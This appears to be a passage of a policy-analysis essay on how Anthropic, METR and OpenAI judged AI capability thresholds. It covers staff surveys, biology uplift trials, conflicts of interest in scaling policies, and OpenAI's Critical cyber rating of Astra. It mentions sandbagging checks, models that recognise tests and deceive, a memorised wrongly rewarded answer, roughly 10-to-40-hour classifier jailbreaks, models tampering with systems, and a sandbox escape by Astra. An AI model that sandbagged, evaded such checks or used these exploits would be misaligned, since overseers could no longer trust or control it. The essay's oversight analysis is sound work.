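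Anthropic called most of its research tests saturated, said it would probably stop using them, and based its conclusion about the AI R&D-4 threshold mainly on a survey of its own staff.

### The survey of 16 employees

Anthropic asked 16 technical employees whether Opus 4.6, with better scaffolding and tools, could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, and concluded that none of them thought so.

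At first, eleven thought it unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic contacted the other five and reports that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or became more pessimistic on reflection.

Anthropic had decided what would follow if a model reached AI R&D-4, but not what result on the survey would count as reaching it. It expected a model at that level to get many positive answers across most kinds of work, but didn't say beforehand how many.

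Taken at face value, 0 out of 16 is weak evidence, because the true share of staff who would answer yes could be as high as 17%, by the same calculation as for a run of failed attacks. This assumes that Anthropic chose the 16 at random and that they answered independently. Counting the five original yes answers instead gives an estimate of 31%, with a 95% interval from about 11% to 59%.

In an earlier survey, about Opus 4.5, Anthropic had treated the threshold as not reached if most respondents thought the model couldn't do a junior researcher's job and most thought it made them less than three times as productive. One critic had objected that if even a quarter of the staff thought the model could do the job, this would be substantial evidence that it might. Nearly a third of the Opus 4.6 respondents said that model could do the job before Anthropic followed up.

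Their other answers were more useful for understanding the model. Staff reported that it missed the consequences of changes that the automatic tests didn't cover, had trouble revising a plan when it learned something new, and lost track of large codebases. Some had seen it finish a week's work in less than a day with some help. Anthropic also looked at how its engineers used the model and found that it failed many real tasks that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. These failures are reasons to doubt that the model could replace a researcher, and they suggest what to check in the next model.

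They don't establish how far away the threshold was. In the system card, Anthropic described a "gray zone" where the distance was unclear, and expected with high probability that models in the near future could cross the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated the same month, describes Opus 4.6 as "far from" being able to fully automate research and development in key domains. That may be a harder task than replacing one junior employee, so the statements don't strictly contradict each other, but they give very different impressions of how much time was left.

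The mistake would have had limited consequences, because Anthropic did most of what AI R&D-4 required anyway. It already applied the necessary security standard, and it published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary by Mowshowitz, agrees with the release but argues that the system for deciding on it had broken down, and that every other company's system is worse.

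### METR's objections

In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but found the published evidence inadequate to establish this.

METR's most damaging objection is to the wording of the survey's answers. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 employees had thought there was a 30% chance that the model could replace a junior researcher, they would all have chosen that option, and Anthropic would still have reported 0 out of 16. Surveying more people wouldn't have fixed this. METR suggests adding an option such as "less than 1%" or letting people write in any percentage.

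METR also doubts that employees can answer the question accurately. Its own trials of AI's effect on software developers had made it sceptical of people's estimates of how much AI helps them. The employees had to estimate something harder, the most that anyone could get out of a model, and they might not have used that model for long.

The survey's wording may have led staff to give answers that implied a lower risk. Its title mentioned ASL-4, the next safety level, and its introduction said that Anthropic would use the survey to rule that level in or out. The main question appeared in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. Anthropic then followed up only with the five people whose answers implied a higher risk. METR rates the wording and the follow-up as minor problems. It found no sign of strong pressure on the five, though it saw only summaries of those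 conversations.

One of the five never directly answered the question as Anthropic meant it. In the summary of its original review, METR (2026) objects that Anthropic counted this missing answer as a no. METR expected Anthropic to correct this and wrote a second version of its review on that assumption. The correction makes the report more accurate but barely changes the estimate, since with 15 answers instead of 16 the upper limit rises only from 17% to 18%.

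Even a perfect survey would have missed one danger, because the threshold concerned full automation. METR points out that AI could greatly speed up research without it, for example by writing all the code, running all the experiments and analyzing the results while people chose the direction. The same 16 employees estimated that Opus 4.6 raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%. Those estimates may be badly wrong, for the reason METR gives, but they concern the kind of speedup that the yes-or-no question leaves out.

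METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion mainly because of outside evidence. METR had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a risky field of research. This is good evidence, but much of it didn't exist when Anthropic decided to release the model. METR's assessment also took from March 6 to late April, and by the time METR published it on May 8, Anthropic had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the assessment doesn't cover.

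METR wasn't fully independent. It relied partly on confidential material, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it requested no redactions. METR wants to remove the general veto from future reviews.

### Biology and the zone of ambiguity

Anthropic had the same problem with biological weapons. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show convincingly that it was high. Anthropic (2026) calls this the "zone of ambiguity" in the announcement of its rewritten policy.

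Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48.3% on SecureBio's virology questions, compared with 22.1% for experts. It was also the first Claude model to pass the lower bound on all six short tasks in computational biology. After these results, Anthropic could no longer use its usual reasons to rule out CBRN-4, the threshold for substantially helping a moderately resourced state weapons programme.

Anthropic turned to experiments with people. In one, experts with doctorates wrote instructions for a difficult virology procedure, and graders counted the critical failures, up to a maximum of 18. Anthropic would have treated an average below 1.8 as a sign that it could no longer rule out the capability. The experts who used Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. Anthropic had lowered the threshold from 4.5 after consulting experts, which made the test harder to trigger, but the Opus 4.6 result was above both thresholds.

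The comparison with older models is harder to explain because each group had a different amount of time for the task. Experts averaged 8.4 failures in two days with Opus 4 and 5.6 in four days with Opus 4.5. The Opus 4.6 group had three days and averaged more failures than the Opus 4.5 group, so the newest model appeared less helpful than the one before it. Failures fell as the time available rose, so the differences in time might account for the whole pattern. They hardly matter when comparing a result with the threshold of 1.8 failures, but they mean the test shows very little about whether the models were becoming more helpful.

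#### The wet-lab trial

All of this work was done on paper, but Anthropic also mentions supporting an extensive laboratory trial whose results remained ambiguous. It doesn't name the trial, but probably means one by the research organization Active Site, which the Frontier Model Forum helped fund. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the Active Site trial as the largest of its kind.

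The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet and 76 to use only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a laboratory on tasks that resemble steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome, registered in advance, was whether a participant completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

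Four people with language models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five without them (6.6%). The ratio between the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The models might therefore have cut the success rate by about three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with the models and 18.8% without. At the rates they saw, they estimate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A developer that had promised to add safeguards only after a significant result would have had about a 64% chance of missing such a doubling.

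The trial was much more informative about where the models helped. People with the models did at least slightly better on four of the five individual tasks and got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded with the models and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Those with the models also succeeded about six days sooner. By pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that a model makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is exploratory.

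The chat records suggest why the final success rates were so similar. Participants could get usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for assembling DNA, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. A later model that made fewer of these mistakes might help much more, so they are worth tracking. Participants also had trouble using the models well, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

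*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found a large effect when novices worked on a computer instead of in a laboratory. With language models, they scored 27.7% on the written virology questions, above the virologists' average, compared with 5.1% with only the internet. In the laboratory trial, the same kind of help made no clear difference to who finished.

#### Overtaken by newer models

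Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior researchers, writes in a post for METR (2026) that companies released four new frontier models during the trial. Participants could use new models as they arrived, but one came out only four days before the end. Hong and colleagues published their results on February 18, 2026, about two weeks after Anthropic released Opus 4.6. Readers who wanted to know about Opus 4.6 had to extrapolate from models released in August 2025 or earlier.

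Righetti proposes running large trials about twice a year to check the quick tests that developers run on every model. The trial cost $1.9 million, comparable to the cost of building a leading biology benchmark, so he sees a lack of skilled staff as the bigger obstacle. He acknowledges that his plan works only if developers can still tighten safeguards after release. It wouldn't help with a model whose weights anyone can download.

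The trial can still be useful after newer models have appeared. It measured how often novices succeed without AI, a rate experts had disagreed about, and found that the models helped less than most of those experts had expected. It also showed that high scores on written tests can overstate how much a model helps a beginner. But its result can't show that a new model is safe, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it as an estimate of the worst case.

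### The models after Opus 4.6

The saturated tests still produced scores. A digest of Anthropic's system cards, also headed *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that Mythos Preview sped up the low-level code by a factor of 399, compared with 190 for Opus 4.6 on the standard scaffold. This is a useful sign of progress if the conditions were the same. It adds no evidence about whether Mythos Preview had reached AI R&D-4, because Opus 4.6 had already passed the test and had done slightly better than Mythos Preview with the experimental scaffold.

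Anthropic didn't make Mythos Preview generally available, mainly because of its ability to find and exploit software flaws. The company's policy doesn't appear to have required this. According to the Opus 4.6 card, the policy had no formal threshold for cyber capabilities, and the rewritten policy's first risk report covers sabotage, automated research, and two kinds of threat from chemical and biological weapons. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August 2026 edition, Mowshowitz still finds it odd that cyberattacks are missing from the main threats. Anthropic had to act on what it had learned about the model outside its formal thresholds, because a developer that looked only at those could have released it.

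By July, Anthropic was relying partly on comparison. In its card for Claude Opus 5, it argues that the model is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had already judged to pose a very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 shows no new worrying tendencies. This is a sensible way to avoid repeating work, but the conclusion about Opus 5 is no more reliable than the one about Fable 5. The comparison also can't be used for a model that is more capable than all earlier ones.

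### What it takes to explain a result

A developer that wants to know why a model passed or failed has to look at individual attempts. For the research tests, it has to sort failures by cause. If a model fails because a tool crashed, the score understates its ability. If it fails because it can't revise a bad plan, better tools may not help. For this reason, the staff survey and the chat records from the laboratory trial were more informative than the headline results.

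Reading transcripts can suggest a cause, but the developer has to run an experiment to check it. To find out whether the extra day explained why there were fewer failures with Opus 4.5, Anthropic could give new groups the same model and different amounts of time. It could also remove one part of the experimental scaffold at a time to find out what made it so effective. Neither experiment needs a threshold, and each could change what the developer expects from the next model.

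*Measuring AI R&D Automation* also recommends looking beyond controlled tests. It proposes 14 measures of how far AI has automated AI research, including staff surveys and records of how the work is done. METR likewise suggests that Anthropic track how quickly its algorithms become more efficient. This would show a speedup even if no model could replace a whole employee.

Researchers can sometimes find the cause of a model's behavior inside the model. During training, Opus 4.6 worked on a geometry problem whose answer was 24, repeatedly calculated 24, and then kept writing 48. Anthropic had accidentally rewarded 48 as the correct answer. Using an attribution graph, which traces how a model's internal features contribute to its output, researchers linked the 48 to a feature for saying "48" that was active while the model was still reading the problem. The model had apparently memorized the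 wrong answer. Automatic grading would have marked 48 as correct, so the score alone would not have revealed the faulty answer key or its effect on the model.

### Whether understanding can support a decision

In *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023), Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher now at Anthropic, proposed requiring developers to show that they understand their models, in addition to testing what the models do. His main worry was deception: a model that pursued its own goals and recognized tests could behave well in all of them, so good behaviour couldn't prove that its goals were safe. A developer that understood how the model produced its behaviour might be able to distinguish such a model from a safe one. Hubinger left open how developers should gain this understanding, and regarded measuring it as the main difficulty.

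The argument has become stronger since then, because models are now much better at recognizing tests. It also applies to capabilities. A developer that knew why a model failed could say whether a better scaffold would change the result.

But current methods are hard to rely on for a release decision. To check whether Opus 4.6 was deliberately doing badly on biology questions, Anthropic suppressed the model's internal signs of test recognition and refusal. The scores barely changed, which is mildly reassuring, but it could mean either that the model was doing its best or that Anthropic had suppressed the wrong thing. Anthropic called the check preliminary and ran it on two sets of questions from a public benchmark, not on the dangerous-capability tests that its policy required.

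A developer could measure how often such methods work by training faults into models and asking a separate team to find them. If the team found all 20 of 20 planted faults, the method could still miss up to 14% of faults of that kind. Faults that arise on their own might also be harder to find than planted ones. A method like this can already justify further investigation or a delay when it finds something. Using it to clear a dangerous model when it finds nothing would require much better evidence of how often it fails.

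Until then, a developer can at least state when its explanation would stop applying. Anthropic did so in the sabotage chapter of its February risk report. It would need to reconsider its argument if, for example, a new model had at least five times as much reinforcement learning as the previous one, if a new model scored above 60% on the test of hidden side tasks, or if researchers built a model that could get past the full set of alignment checks. These conditions are easier to verify than a claim to understand the model, and an outsider with access to the results could check whether Anthropic had reconsidered its argument when one was met.

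## When a costly response biases the assessment

When Anthropic checked the answers to its survey about Opus 4.6, it followed up only with the five employees whose answers implied that the model might have reached the threshold. Any mistakes in the other eleven employees' answers stayed in the result. A bias like this can be unintentional, and may arise because a company has much more to lose from finding that its model is dangerous than from finding that it isn't.

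The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If the company finds that a model has crossed a threshold, it must do something very expensive.
2. The people who judge the evidence work for the company.
3. The evidence is ambiguous, so an honest person could read it either way.
4. Their judgement will therefore tend to drift towards "not crossed".

Cost should affect the decision. Under the rule p > C/(C + L), a developer needs stronger evidence for a two-year pause than for an extra filter. But cost shouldn't affect p, the estimate of how likely the model is to be dangerous, and a rule that ties the pause to the finding makes it hard to keep cost out of that estimate. Suppose staff think there is a 20% chance that a model has crossed a threshold, and that a pause is worth its cost only above 30%. If the policy requires a pause unless they can rule the capability out, staff who report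 20% must either pause against their own judgement or break the policy. Their only other option is to persuade themselves that they can rule the capability out.

An assessment can drift in the company's favour even if every decision in it is reasonable. Suppose it involves five judgement calls, such as which tests to count and how to read an unclear answer. If staff settle each one slightly in the company's favour, so that each call makes the odds of danger look 1.5 times lower than they should, together they make the odds look 1.5^5 ≈ 7.6 times lower. An even chance that the model has crossed the threshold then looks like a 12% chance.

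### An account from inside Anthropic

Karnofsky, who had promoted if-then commitments before he joined Anthropic, described this kind of pressure as an insider. He began advising the company on its Responsible Scaling Policy about a year after it adopted the policy, and joined full-time in January 2025. He led the work on version 3, which Anthropic released on February 24, 2026, and explained his reasons in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026).

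Karnofsky writes that risk assessment under the old policy was subject to "distortive pressures". Staff knew it could be extremely damaging to the company to declare that a model had crossed CBRN-4 (the threshold for helping a state weapons programme) or AI R&D-5 (the threshold for dramatically speeding up AI progress). He also thought such a declaration would bring little public benefit. He felt enormous pressure to find that the models lacked these capabilities and that safeguards were on track to be strong enough. But he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls.

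His account embarrasses his employer, which is a reason to believe it. But he had been pushing for the new policy since February 2025, and the pressure is one of his main arguments for it. He also can't easily tell whether the pressure changed any results, because people who make slightly biased judgments usually find them reasonable. His account is therefore good evidence that the pressure existed but weak evidence about its effect.

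METR found flaws in the wording and follow-up of the Opus 4.6 survey, all of which favoured a finding of lower risk. This isn't clear evidence that a costly response biased the assessment, because the survey concerned AI R&D-4, a lower threshold, and Anthropic was already doing most of what that threshold required. Either a modest cost is enough to create a bias, or the flaws had some other cause, such as haste or a sincere belief that the model wasn't close to the threshold.

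### Testing the premises

#### The cost of crossing

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. People generally took this to mean that at the higher thresholds Anthropic would have to protect its models' weights from state-backed attackers. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready by then without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so tightly that the effect would be similar.

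Earlier versions of the policy did let Anthropic loosen its restrictions, as Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the research organization GovAI. At first it could do so only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version, it could do so if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, and it would then have to make the case for regulation to the US government. Anthropic could also rewrite the policy, as it eventually did.

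The obligation was therefore weaker than the argument assumes, but using the escape clause would also have had a downside. When METR first proposed such clauses in 2023, it wanted any developer using one to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe. A company might be reluctant to reach a finding that required such an announcement, even if no pause followed.

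Anthropic has also made a finding that required a costly response, even though the evidence was ambiguous. In May 2025, its own staff decided to activate its ASL-3 safeguards because they could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from chemical and biological weapons was low. Anthropic was able to carry out this response because researchers had built classifiers that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. This suggests that the bias depends on whether the company is able to carry out the response, and that in-house judgement doesn't automatically produce it.

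A company can also make a required response less demanding. In the same month, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that these insiders barely affected the risk, since weapons-makers were more likely to get unguarded access through a jailbreak than by stealing the model. That may well be right, but anyone who checked only whether the company had declared the threshold crossed would have missed the change.

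#### Who makes the judgement

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's scaling policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The latest version of the policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), bars anyone with a financial interest in Anthropic from serving as an external reviewer, a standard that would exclude all of the company's own staff, including these two.

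Some employees took the job because they worry about catastrophic risk, and an employee who suspects that the company has broken the policy can report it anonymously. Both factors make the drift weaker and less predictable, but they matter less if the people who make the final decision are also responsible for the company's revenue.

#### How much room the evidence leaves

The premise that test results are ambiguous is the best supported. Anthropic calls the problem the "zone of ambiguity," and more than nine months after activating ASL-3, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Clearer tests would leave less room for the company's interests to affect the assessment. If every test at a threshold gave the same result, staff could avoid acting on it only by denying clear evidence.

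### What version 3 changed

Karnofsky thinks the old policy was meant to serve three purposes at once: recommending what would make AI safe worldwide, providing a framework for assessing risk in public, and pushing the company to build safeguards. Version 3 of the policy separates these purposes.

| Part | Content | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations for the industry | The safeguards that every leading developer would need at each threshold | To promote them, but not to follow them alone |
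| Risk Reports | The current level of risk from Anthropic's models, including important ones that only its staff use, and the reasons for continuing | To publish one every three to six months |
| Frontier Safety Roadmap | Public goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy | To report its progress, and to try not to weaken a goal just because it can't meet it |

Anthropic also dropped language implying that it would pause even if other developers did not. It argues that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It kept its existing safeguards, but protection against state-backed thieves is now only a recommendation for the industry.

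Some promises to delay remain for "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated research. If Anthropic is about to have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic must delay until its own precautions are at least as good. But if one competitor is close behind and careless, neither promise applies.

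Public goals may work without the threat of a pause. In February 2026, Anthropic set itself the goal of finding ways around its weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company built an automated system and met the goal on October 6, almost three months early. But Anthropic had chosen a goal it was moderately confident of achieving, and it judged its own success.

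Anthropic revised version 3 four times by July. In April it clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Later that month it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers.

Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, changed the threshold for automated research. A model now crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause, but not if progress stays at its old speed, even if it would be far slower without AI. This choice is defensible because Anthropic wants to identify the start of runaway self-improvement, but it makes the threshold harder to cross. Crossing it would still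 bring some obligations, so version 3 reduced but didn't remove the incentive to find that a model is below the threshold.

### Whether the conflict of interest remains

In effect, the critics charge that Anthropic removed the commitment but kept the conflict of interest. Its executives still judge the evidence, and they now have more freedom to decide how to respond. Karnofsky agrees, up to a point, that vague, flexible policies leave more room for motivated reasoning. He replies that AI changes too fast for anyone to write good binding rules years ahead. A bad rule, he argues, can commit a company to work that does little for safety, and staff who think a rule unreasonable will try to satisfy its wording and ignore its purpose.

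Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes the policy as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He sees little in its list of thresholds that would bind Anthropic to do anything beyond what it already believes is right. He considers the most important parts to be the regular Risk Reports, the Roadmap, and the points at which executives, the board or the trust could block a big advance in capabilities.

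Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where Karnofsky posted his essay, made a harsher criticism in the comments. He said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance, and he regards the change as a broken promise. Evan Hubinger, who had defended the old policy, answered that it did state when Anthropic would pause, and that whether the company might later rewrite it was a separate question. Habryka compared this to a website that promises never to share private messages, then changes its privacy policy a week later and shares them. He argued that if a company's leaders can rewrite a rule, a pause depends on whether they want one.

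That objection applies equally to the old policy. If Anthropic's leaders could always have rewritten the rule, it offered little protection, and Anthropic gave up less than it seems by changing it. But a rule that easy to escape shouldn't have put enormous pressure on anyone, which is a problem for Karnofsky. The rule was probably hard to change in practice. Karnofsky says the rewrite took a year of effort, and staff who expected to live with the old requirements had reason to fear them.

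Habryka concluded that people should give up on if-then commitments and press for laws that slow AI development directly, such as liability for harm or a moratorium on new data centres. Karnofsky saw almost no political support for slowing AI down, but thought that testing for dangerous capabilities and adding safeguards to match had already changed what companies do.

#### GovAI's assessment

Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to version 3, then became more positive. They saw three options for Anthropic. It could keep the commitment and actually pause, and fall behind. It could keep the commitment and use the escape clause, which would give it a reason to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the commitment, explain why, and disclose more. They prefer the third because they think being honest about constraints is better than making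 commitments a company won't keep.

Williams and Freund still think that without the commitment, Anthropic is more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a credible warning to the rest of the world, and a Risk Report that finds the risk too high but justifies deployment anyway won't cause the same alarm. Other companies may copy the weaker commitments without the added disclosure. Williams and Freund write that, as things stand, Anthropic will effectively be "grading its own homework", and they suggest promises it could easily have made on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability.

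Their preference depends partly on their earlier forecast that Anthropic was unlikely to pause, which led them to see little value in the promise. Someone who gave the old commitment even a one-in-four chance of holding in an emergency could accept the rest of their reasoning and still think Anthropic gave up too much.

### Other ways to reduce the bias

#### Cheaper responses at lower thresholds

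If a finding triggers a less burdensome response, the people making it have less reason to avoid it. Anthropic suggests in version 3.4 that it may be sensible to add thresholds that come earlier or are easier to measure, and that require less demanding safeguards.

Anthropic had already done something similar. When it launched Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later model that was clearly more capable. It therefore had to write one for Opus 4.6 whether or not the model had reached AI R&D-4, so the disputed survey mattered much less.

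Karnofsky cites ASL-3 as evidence that achievable targets work. To make the classifiers hard to get around, Anthropic needed help from teams with different managers and priorities, and someone had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked. He believes the company wouldn't have achieved the same protection without something like the policy, though he isn't sure it was worth all the effort.

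A response that is easy to carry out may also be too weak. Habryka estimated that about ten hours of work would get around any model's safeguards, which would hardly slow down someone building a biological weapon. Others replied that his example involved a chemical weapon, which those classifiers weren't meant to cover, and he accepted that he might be wrong. One person who had worked on that attack said they later found a method for biology after roughly 40 hours, and that it had since been patched. Even a well-designed series of small responses ends in a large one, and the pressure to deny that a model has reached that point would return when the danger was greatest.

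#### Outside assessors

The pause doesn't cost an outside assessor money. To keep its external reviews independent, Anthropic excludes any organization with a financial interest in the company and any reviewer with a close personal relationship to an employee. It also wants to avoid organizations whose income and reputation depend entirely on companies like itself.

Few organizations may meet this standard. Karnofsky notes that many Anthropic employees share social circles with AI safety researchers and could become major donors to the nonprofits best able to review the company. METR has a prior connection too, since Karnofsky worked with it to develop the original idea in 2023.

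Anthropic must arrange a full outside review only if a model crosses the automated research threshold and the public report leaves out so much that readers couldn't judge the conclusion. Anthropic decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, and if it decides the model hasn't, it avoids the compulsory review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review anyway, but Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust hadn't done so for the August 2026 report.

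Anthropic has voluntarily invited reviews, and the terms have improved. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. For reviews that METR published in November, Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so.

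Anthropic gave METR extensive internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers have a second opinion from people who wouldn't lose out from a pause, but they can't check most of the evidence.

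Outside assessors don't remove the ambiguity. METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine them.

#### Automatic triggers

A company could also let a test result trigger the response, with no judgement in between. Anthropic's 2023 policy worked partly like this. If a model showed a set level of ability to copy itself and survive on its own, the company had to apply its stricter ASL-3 safeguards. In October 2024, Anthropic turned this threshold into a "checkpoint" that would prompt more testing, because it no longer thought that level of ability called for those safeguards.

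At the same time, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance, because they could miss new dangers or set off a response too early. It instead required its staff to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. The weaknesses of preset tests are real, since a trigger that measures the wrong thing gives a wrong result even when everyone applies it honestly.

Still, people who choose a trigger before a model exists don't know which product it will delay, which protects their judgement from some of the pressure. But staff can still weaken the test by putting less effort into elicitation, or change the rule when a model gets close to the trigger. An automatic trigger is easiest to defend when the response causes little disruption, because a false alarm then does little harm and nobody gains much by preventing the response.

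### Whether the reports have become more candid

Karnofsky expected Risk Reports to be more honest once Anthropic no longer attached excessive consequences to particular conclusions. A direct test would give two groups of assessors the same evidence, but tell one group that a finding of "crossed" means a long pause and the other that it means only a published report. No AI company appears to have tried this. The evidence from Anthropic compares one company before and after the change, while its models and the outside scrutiny were also changing.

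Anthropic was sometimes candid under the old policy. On February 10, 2026, two weeks before it introduced version 3, it wrote that ruling out AI R&D-4 was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Outside reviews had also begun. METR published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* in October 2025. For a further review in March 2026, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report on Opus 4.6.

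The first Risk Report under version 3 was not clearly better. Anthropic counted a missing survey answer as a no, and METR accepted the report's conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic had already dropped the costly response by then, but the survey was done under the old policy.

The August report contained much more bad news. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic had disclosed an 11-month gap in its safeguards and downgraded its own verdict from February. According to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), the company also raised a category of risk that included models tampering with an organization's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low".

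These disclosures fit Karnofsky's prediction, but they have other explanations. Version 3 requires Anthropic to report any notable case in which its safeguards differed from what it had described, so it may have had to disclose the gap. It raised the risk level after its models had carried out cyberattacks during internal tests, which may have prompted the change. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic conceded versions of his objections at several points in the report but left its conclusions unchanged, so a company that becomes more open about its evidence may not become any less favourable in its final judgement.

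Outsiders still disagreed with Anthropic about a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. A lasting bias at Anthropic could explain this disagreement, but so could two honest readings of unclear evidence.

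A finding of danger was also bad for business when a company had not promised to pause. In November, while preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic said it had activated part of its policy, according to a Financial Times report summarized in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). A company that wanted only to reassure investors would probably not have announced this.

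On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). He still opposed halting AI development, which he called infeasible and undesirable in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), but he wanted to slow it down and proposed laws that would require audits and embedded outside evaluators. The pause was a costly step, and Anthropic took it nine months after dropping its implied promise to take one. But no published rule had specified which evidence would lead to the pause, so outsiders couldn't check whether the company should have acted sooner.

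## Using both kinds in sequence

A developer with a worrying but uncertain result can take reversible precautions, such as pausing a training run or cutting a model off from the internet, and then run a separate test to decide on a permanent response. Drug companies similarly follow exploratory trials with confirmatory ones. The first result has to justify the precautions only until the second test is done.

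Under the cost rule, a developer can therefore act on weaker evidence. Suppose a pause costs c a week and the second test takes t weeks. The precautions cost ct, and the developer should take them when

p > ct / (ct + L)

If L is 99 and c is 0.5, the threshold is 1% for a two-week pause and about 9% for a 20-week one. A 5% chance of danger would justify the short pause but not the long one. This assumes that L is the same however long the test takes, which would be true if the developer would otherwise publish the model's weights immediately.

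The first stage is also decision-triggering if the developer promised these precautions in advance, but exploratory if the developer improvises them. OpenAI's handling of Astra in August 2026 had elements of both.

### How OpenAI rated Astra

On August 7, after a few days of testing, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out a Critical cyber capability in Astra. It based this judgment on preliminary evaluations and expert assessments, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

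OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. It also restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and monitored every use of it as an agent. These steps overlapped with the training pause that followed the Hugging Face incident, which didn't involve Astra, so it is hard to tell how much of the August slowdown came from the capability finding. On August 18, many workloads were still waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computation needed to run the monitored models.

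OpenAI also gathered better evidence. Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench might have come partly from its training data, so OpenAI built the second version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. OpenAI reports that Astra got its own code to run much more often than Sol did and used far fewer tokens. Astra also discovered two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack, which memorized answers can't explain.

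In separate assessments, experts had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, its attack broke out of the sandbox (the barrier that keeps a malicious page away from the rest of the computer) and ran commands on the machine. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control. On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical threshold.

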